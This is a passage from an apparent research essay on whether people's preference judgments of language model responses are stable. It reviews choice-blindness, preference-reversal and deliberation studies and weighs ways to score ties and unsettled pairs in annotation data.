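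But Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, recount that Chen and Risen got the same result in 2010 when people chose only after giving both ratings, so the choice couldn't have affected either. Chen and Risen attributed this to stable preferences that any single rating captured imperfectly. In their view, the choice only revealed which painting people had liked more all along.

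The third umpire's view is that people build a preference while they are answering. The best evidence is that their preferences can change in a predictable direction when an experimenter asks in a different way. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between two bets and later name the lowest price at which they would sell each one:

- The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
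- The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Since 88% of everyone priced the riskier bet higher, only about 11% of those who chose it can have priced the safer one higher. Random slips wouldn't produce such a one-sided result. Slovic attributes it to people giving more weight to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the amount of money when they set a price.

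Wu applies this view to judgments of model responses. Ghafouri and colleagues do too, but they accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Slovic also notes that the reversals disappeared in some experimental markets with repeated choices, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps people can build lasting preferences when they have a reason to, but annotation jobs seldom give them a reason.

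Alternatively, a user may have several goals and no fixed rate for trading them off. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who argued that people "act as problem solvers, not maximizers" because their goals don't share a common scale. Someone writing to a landlord about a broken boiler may know exactly how brief and how friendly each draft is, but have no view on how much brevity to give up for a friendlier tone.

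Being torn in this way differs from being indifferent. Philosophers separate the two by imagining a small improvement to one of the options. If the user were indifferent between a brief draft and a friendly one, correcting a typo in the brief draft should make them prefer it. If they are still torn after the correction, they weren't indifferent before.

This explanation comes closest to supporting the claim that intent is undetermined, since there may be no fact about which draft the user wanted more. But many other facts about the user's preferences remain, such as that the user would prefer either draft to one that was both longer and colder.

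Finally, a user's intent may settle only after they have thought about a response or tried it. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary may read a full schedule and realize that they mostly wanted to rest. Their first judgment was premature, and a later one is better evidence of what would suit them.

The four explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Retests | Cycles | Strong preferences | More reflection |
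|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference, reported with error | Random changes, with one response winning in the long run | Only as many as noise produces, equally often in each direction | Rarely change | Fewer slips, so agreement rises |
| Preference built during questioning | Answers shift when the wording, order or method changes | May favor one direction if each pair draws attention to a different feature | Can still shift with the question | Could raise or lower agreement, depending on what comes to mind |
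| Several goals, no fixed exchange rate | Changes mostly when each response serves a different goal better | Likely among responses with different strengths | Stable if one response is better on every goal | Little effect unless the person decides which goal matters most |
| Intent that settles later | Early changes, often in one direction, then stability | Become rarer | May reverse after the person tries the response | First answers may change, but later ones agree more |

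Existing data on model responses can't distinguish between these four explanations. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that strong preferences were somewhat more stable than slight ones, which is consistent with all four. The right explanation may also vary between pairs, since the same user could misclick on one and be torn on the next. Having users reflect more would be a useful test because the explanations predict such different results.

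### Does reflection make judgments more consistent?

A limited search found no study in which more context or reflection raised retest agreement on language model responses. The evidence from other tasks is mixed.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices. They then showed the students which choices broke standard rules of rational choice and let them reconsider. The revised choices followed almost all the rules more closely. This would happen if the original choices contained mistakes, or if the students' preferences settled as they thought. But people who have just been shown a contradiction in their choices may remove it without much caring which answer they keep. Choices that are consistent with one another can also change a week later.

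Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, found instead that people who deliberated were less consistent when they rated the same things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. In one experiment, 32 students rated the attractiveness of Chinese characters on a 50-point scale. Those told to think hard about their reasons changed their ratings by 7.9 points on average, compared with 5.8 for those who went with their first impression. In another, 60 students rated the taste of jelly beans. Ratings changed by 4.7 points with deliberation, 3.2 with first impressions and 3.4 with no instruction either way, so thinking hard seemed to make people less consistent than usual.

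Nordgren and Dijksterhuis suggest that deliberation makes people weigh an object's features differently from one occasion to the next. They report that the harm to consistency depends on how complex the information is, which would be a problem for anyone comparing two long responses. However, the samples were small and the result for Chinese characters was borderline (p = 0.05). The deliberation was also brief. Students who tried to think hard spent 4.6 seconds on each character initially, and the others spent 2.4, so we can infer little about a user who spends ten minutes comparing two travel plans.

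Some studies have examined whether annotators agree with each other more when they take more care. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), agreement rose slightly after annotators reviewed their answers, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.82 to 0.89 on a movie-rating task and from 0.69 to 0.73 on a question-answering task. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of responses before choosing one. Those who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. Going back and forth probably indicates that the pair was hard and did not cause the disagreement. Neither result shows whether individual annotators became more consistent with themselves.

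A direct test would randomly assign some users to think for longer, or to use a response for their actual task, before judging a pair. All users would then judge the same pair at least twice more, some days apart. Two later judgments are necessary because an ordinary retest has only one, so an intent that settled after the first judgment would look like inconsistency.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

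Wu tested whether people notice when an experimenter switches their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them one response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. In 91% of the 200 switched trials, the person didn't report the switch in their explanation.

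In one case, a participant chose a response that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this other response as specific and accurate.

The design made switches easy to miss. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the two responses side by side, so people had to rely on memory. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. Wu also counted a switch as detected only if the participant's explanation explicitly said the response wasn't the one they had chosen, so a complaint about its quality didn't count. Eleven people reported at least one switch at the time, and nine others described the switching in a questionnaire afterward.

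Experiments with photos of faces suggest that how often people report that their choice was switched depends heavily on how easy it is to object. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people reported only 17% of switches while explaining their choices. After the researchers had also asked whether they noticed any problems, 75% of participants had reported at least one switch. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, included a button labeled "I actually prefer the other face", and participants clicked it on 63% of switched trials. The two studies used different photos and procedures, so the button may not account for the whole difference.

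Wu's result is still good evidence that people have limited access to their reasons. If someone can explain a choice they never made, they may also explain a real choice by looking at the response and finding something to praise. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found a similar problem without deceiving participants. People believed that urgency determined whether they wanted AI to draft an email, but their choices depended more on how much effort the email would take.

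But a person can have a stable preference, such as for a brand of coffee, without knowing the reason for it. Wu concludes that people construct their preferences during annotation, but the experiment can't establish this because nobody judged the same pair twice. The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of choices would have changed on a retest.

Johansson and colleagues measured both whether people notice a switched choice and whether they repeat their choices. Forty people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photo they had rejected. Later in the session, they chose again from the same pairs. Participants missed about two-thirds of the switches, but they picked the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no switch. Missing a switch is therefore very weak evidence about whether a choice is stable.

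After a switch, people chose their original face again only 56.6% of the time, which shows that an event after one judgment can alter the next. Some people may have been repeating what they wrongly believed they had chosen. Pärnamets and colleagues found that people who had missed a switch correctly said whether a face was their original choice only 44% of the time, although they recognized the faces about as well as people who had noticed.

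The effect also didn't last in the study by Taya and colleagues. On the day of the experiment, people rated the chosen face 0.91 standard deviations above the rejected one if there had been no switch, but only 0.38 above it after a switch. About two weeks later, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. The original preference seems to have come back, which favors the view that people had a stable preference over the view that they built a new one each time.

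People's explanations can likewise reflect their original preference even when they don't explicitly defend it. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62% of the answers from people who did not notice a switch still matched their initial preference, while 20% implied a significant change. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fit the response they had originally picked.

### Judging a response is different from having a goal

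Even if a judgment is unstable, the goal behind it may be clear. The person with the broken boiler wants a plumber to come. If either draft would get the landlord to send one, they might choose differently every day without their goal changing. A user can also know their goal but misjudge which response serves it, perhaps by always choosing a friendly draft that leaves out the address.

A system can therefore serve a user's intent more often than it can match their judgments. Suppose a user is certain about 36 of 100 pairs and indifferent on the other 64 because both responses serve their goal. If they choose at random on those 64, no system can expect to match more than 68 of their choices. But a system that gets the 36 right serves the user in all 100 cases, whatever it picks for the rest.

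Stable judgments can also be mistaken. If a user makes the same choice every time but picks the less useful response on 20 pairs out of 100, a system could match all their choices and still give them the better response only 80 times. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes the same point about groups, whose members can agree because they all misread the task in the same way.

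In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared the plans people expected to help them with the plans that did. They gave 126 people math and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants first said which plan would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then assigned them one of the two plans at random, and they had three minutes to find the answer with a calculator or a search tool. The researchers used people's accuracy and speed, adjusted for differences in skill, to work out which plan had helped more.

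The plan that most people preferred was often not the more helpful one. Preferences predicted the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers examined 129 cases where people preferred the less helpful plan, and inferred that these people had overlooked flaws, trusted steps that looked good on the surface, or disliked unfamiliar methods.

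Part of this gap could be noise in the measure of helpfulness. There were 4,388 attempts using 600 plans, or about seven per plan. If the success rate is 70% with one plan and 80% with another, the better plan will come out ahead after seven attempts each only about 66% of the time, counting a tie as half. Someone who always knew the better plan would then appear barely more accurate than these users. The researchers also used speed, which should make their measure more reliable than in this example.

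The same study also found that people did about equally well with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected. This result is harder to dismiss because the comparison pools many attempts, which should reduce the effect of chance, and random assignment makes it fair. People's judgments of these plans could have been perfectly repeatable and still been of little use to a developer trying to predict which plan would help someone more.

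Judged accuracy also has a weak influence on users' choices. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes would pick a response with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. About 16% of users gave accuracy no weight at all. Some may care more about other things, but others probably wanted a correct answer and couldn't tell which response had it.

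### Scoring pairs that people haven't settled

The simplest change is to let people call a tie, so that an indifferent user doesn't have to invent a preference. Ties can account for much of the apparent conflict between judgments. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and picked opposite winners on only 10%. In the rest, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. These disagreements were between two people, but the same could happen when one person judges the same comparison twice.

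The drawback of allowing ties is that someone has to decide how to score them. If a tie never counts as a contradiction, a system can get full marks by calling everything a tie. If only exact matches count as consistent, moving from a slight preference to a tie is penalized as much as reversing a strong preference. A tie also doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were useless. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* dealt with this by letting users reject both.

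Researchers could instead grade a system on how well it predicts choice probabilities, which keeps information that a single label loses. But estimating *p* for one pair to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 independent judgments when *p* is close to 0.5. In practice, researchers would have to pool similar pairs, so the estimate would describe a typical pair and might be wrong for any particular one. A *p* of 0.5 could also mean that the user is indifferent, torn or not reading the responses.

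Another option is to mark the pairs on which a person's judgment seems unsettled, and to leave them out or give them less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each kind of problem differently. They would exclude or downweight answers from people with no preference, redesign questions that lead people to construct one, and fix tasks that people misunderstood. Harvey and colleagues also say the remedy depends on the source of the problem, and distinguish error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity.

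Leaving pairs out can remove a lot of data, as it did when *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped ties and slight preferences. A single retest is also a poor way to choose which pairs to mark. If a rater is certain about 36 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 64, they will give the same answer twice on about 32 of the guesses, and those unsettled pairs will pass as settled. If the rater instead has a *p* of 0.8 on every pair, the retest will mark about 32 pairs that are no different from the rest.

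The remaining option is to check whether the user's task succeeded, as Balepur and colleagues did. This comes closest to measuring whether a response served the user's goal, and it can reveal judgments that are consistently wrong. But it takes a lot of time. At up to three minutes per attempt, their experiment could have taken participants more than 200 hours in total, and it produced only about seven attempts per plan. Researchers also have to separate the effect of the response from the skill of the person using it.

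Success is easy to check for a math problem with one right answer. The result of advice on changing careers may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice. Someone who asks for a funny poem may only want to enjoy it, so researchers would have to ask for the user's judgment again to check whether the poem succeeded.
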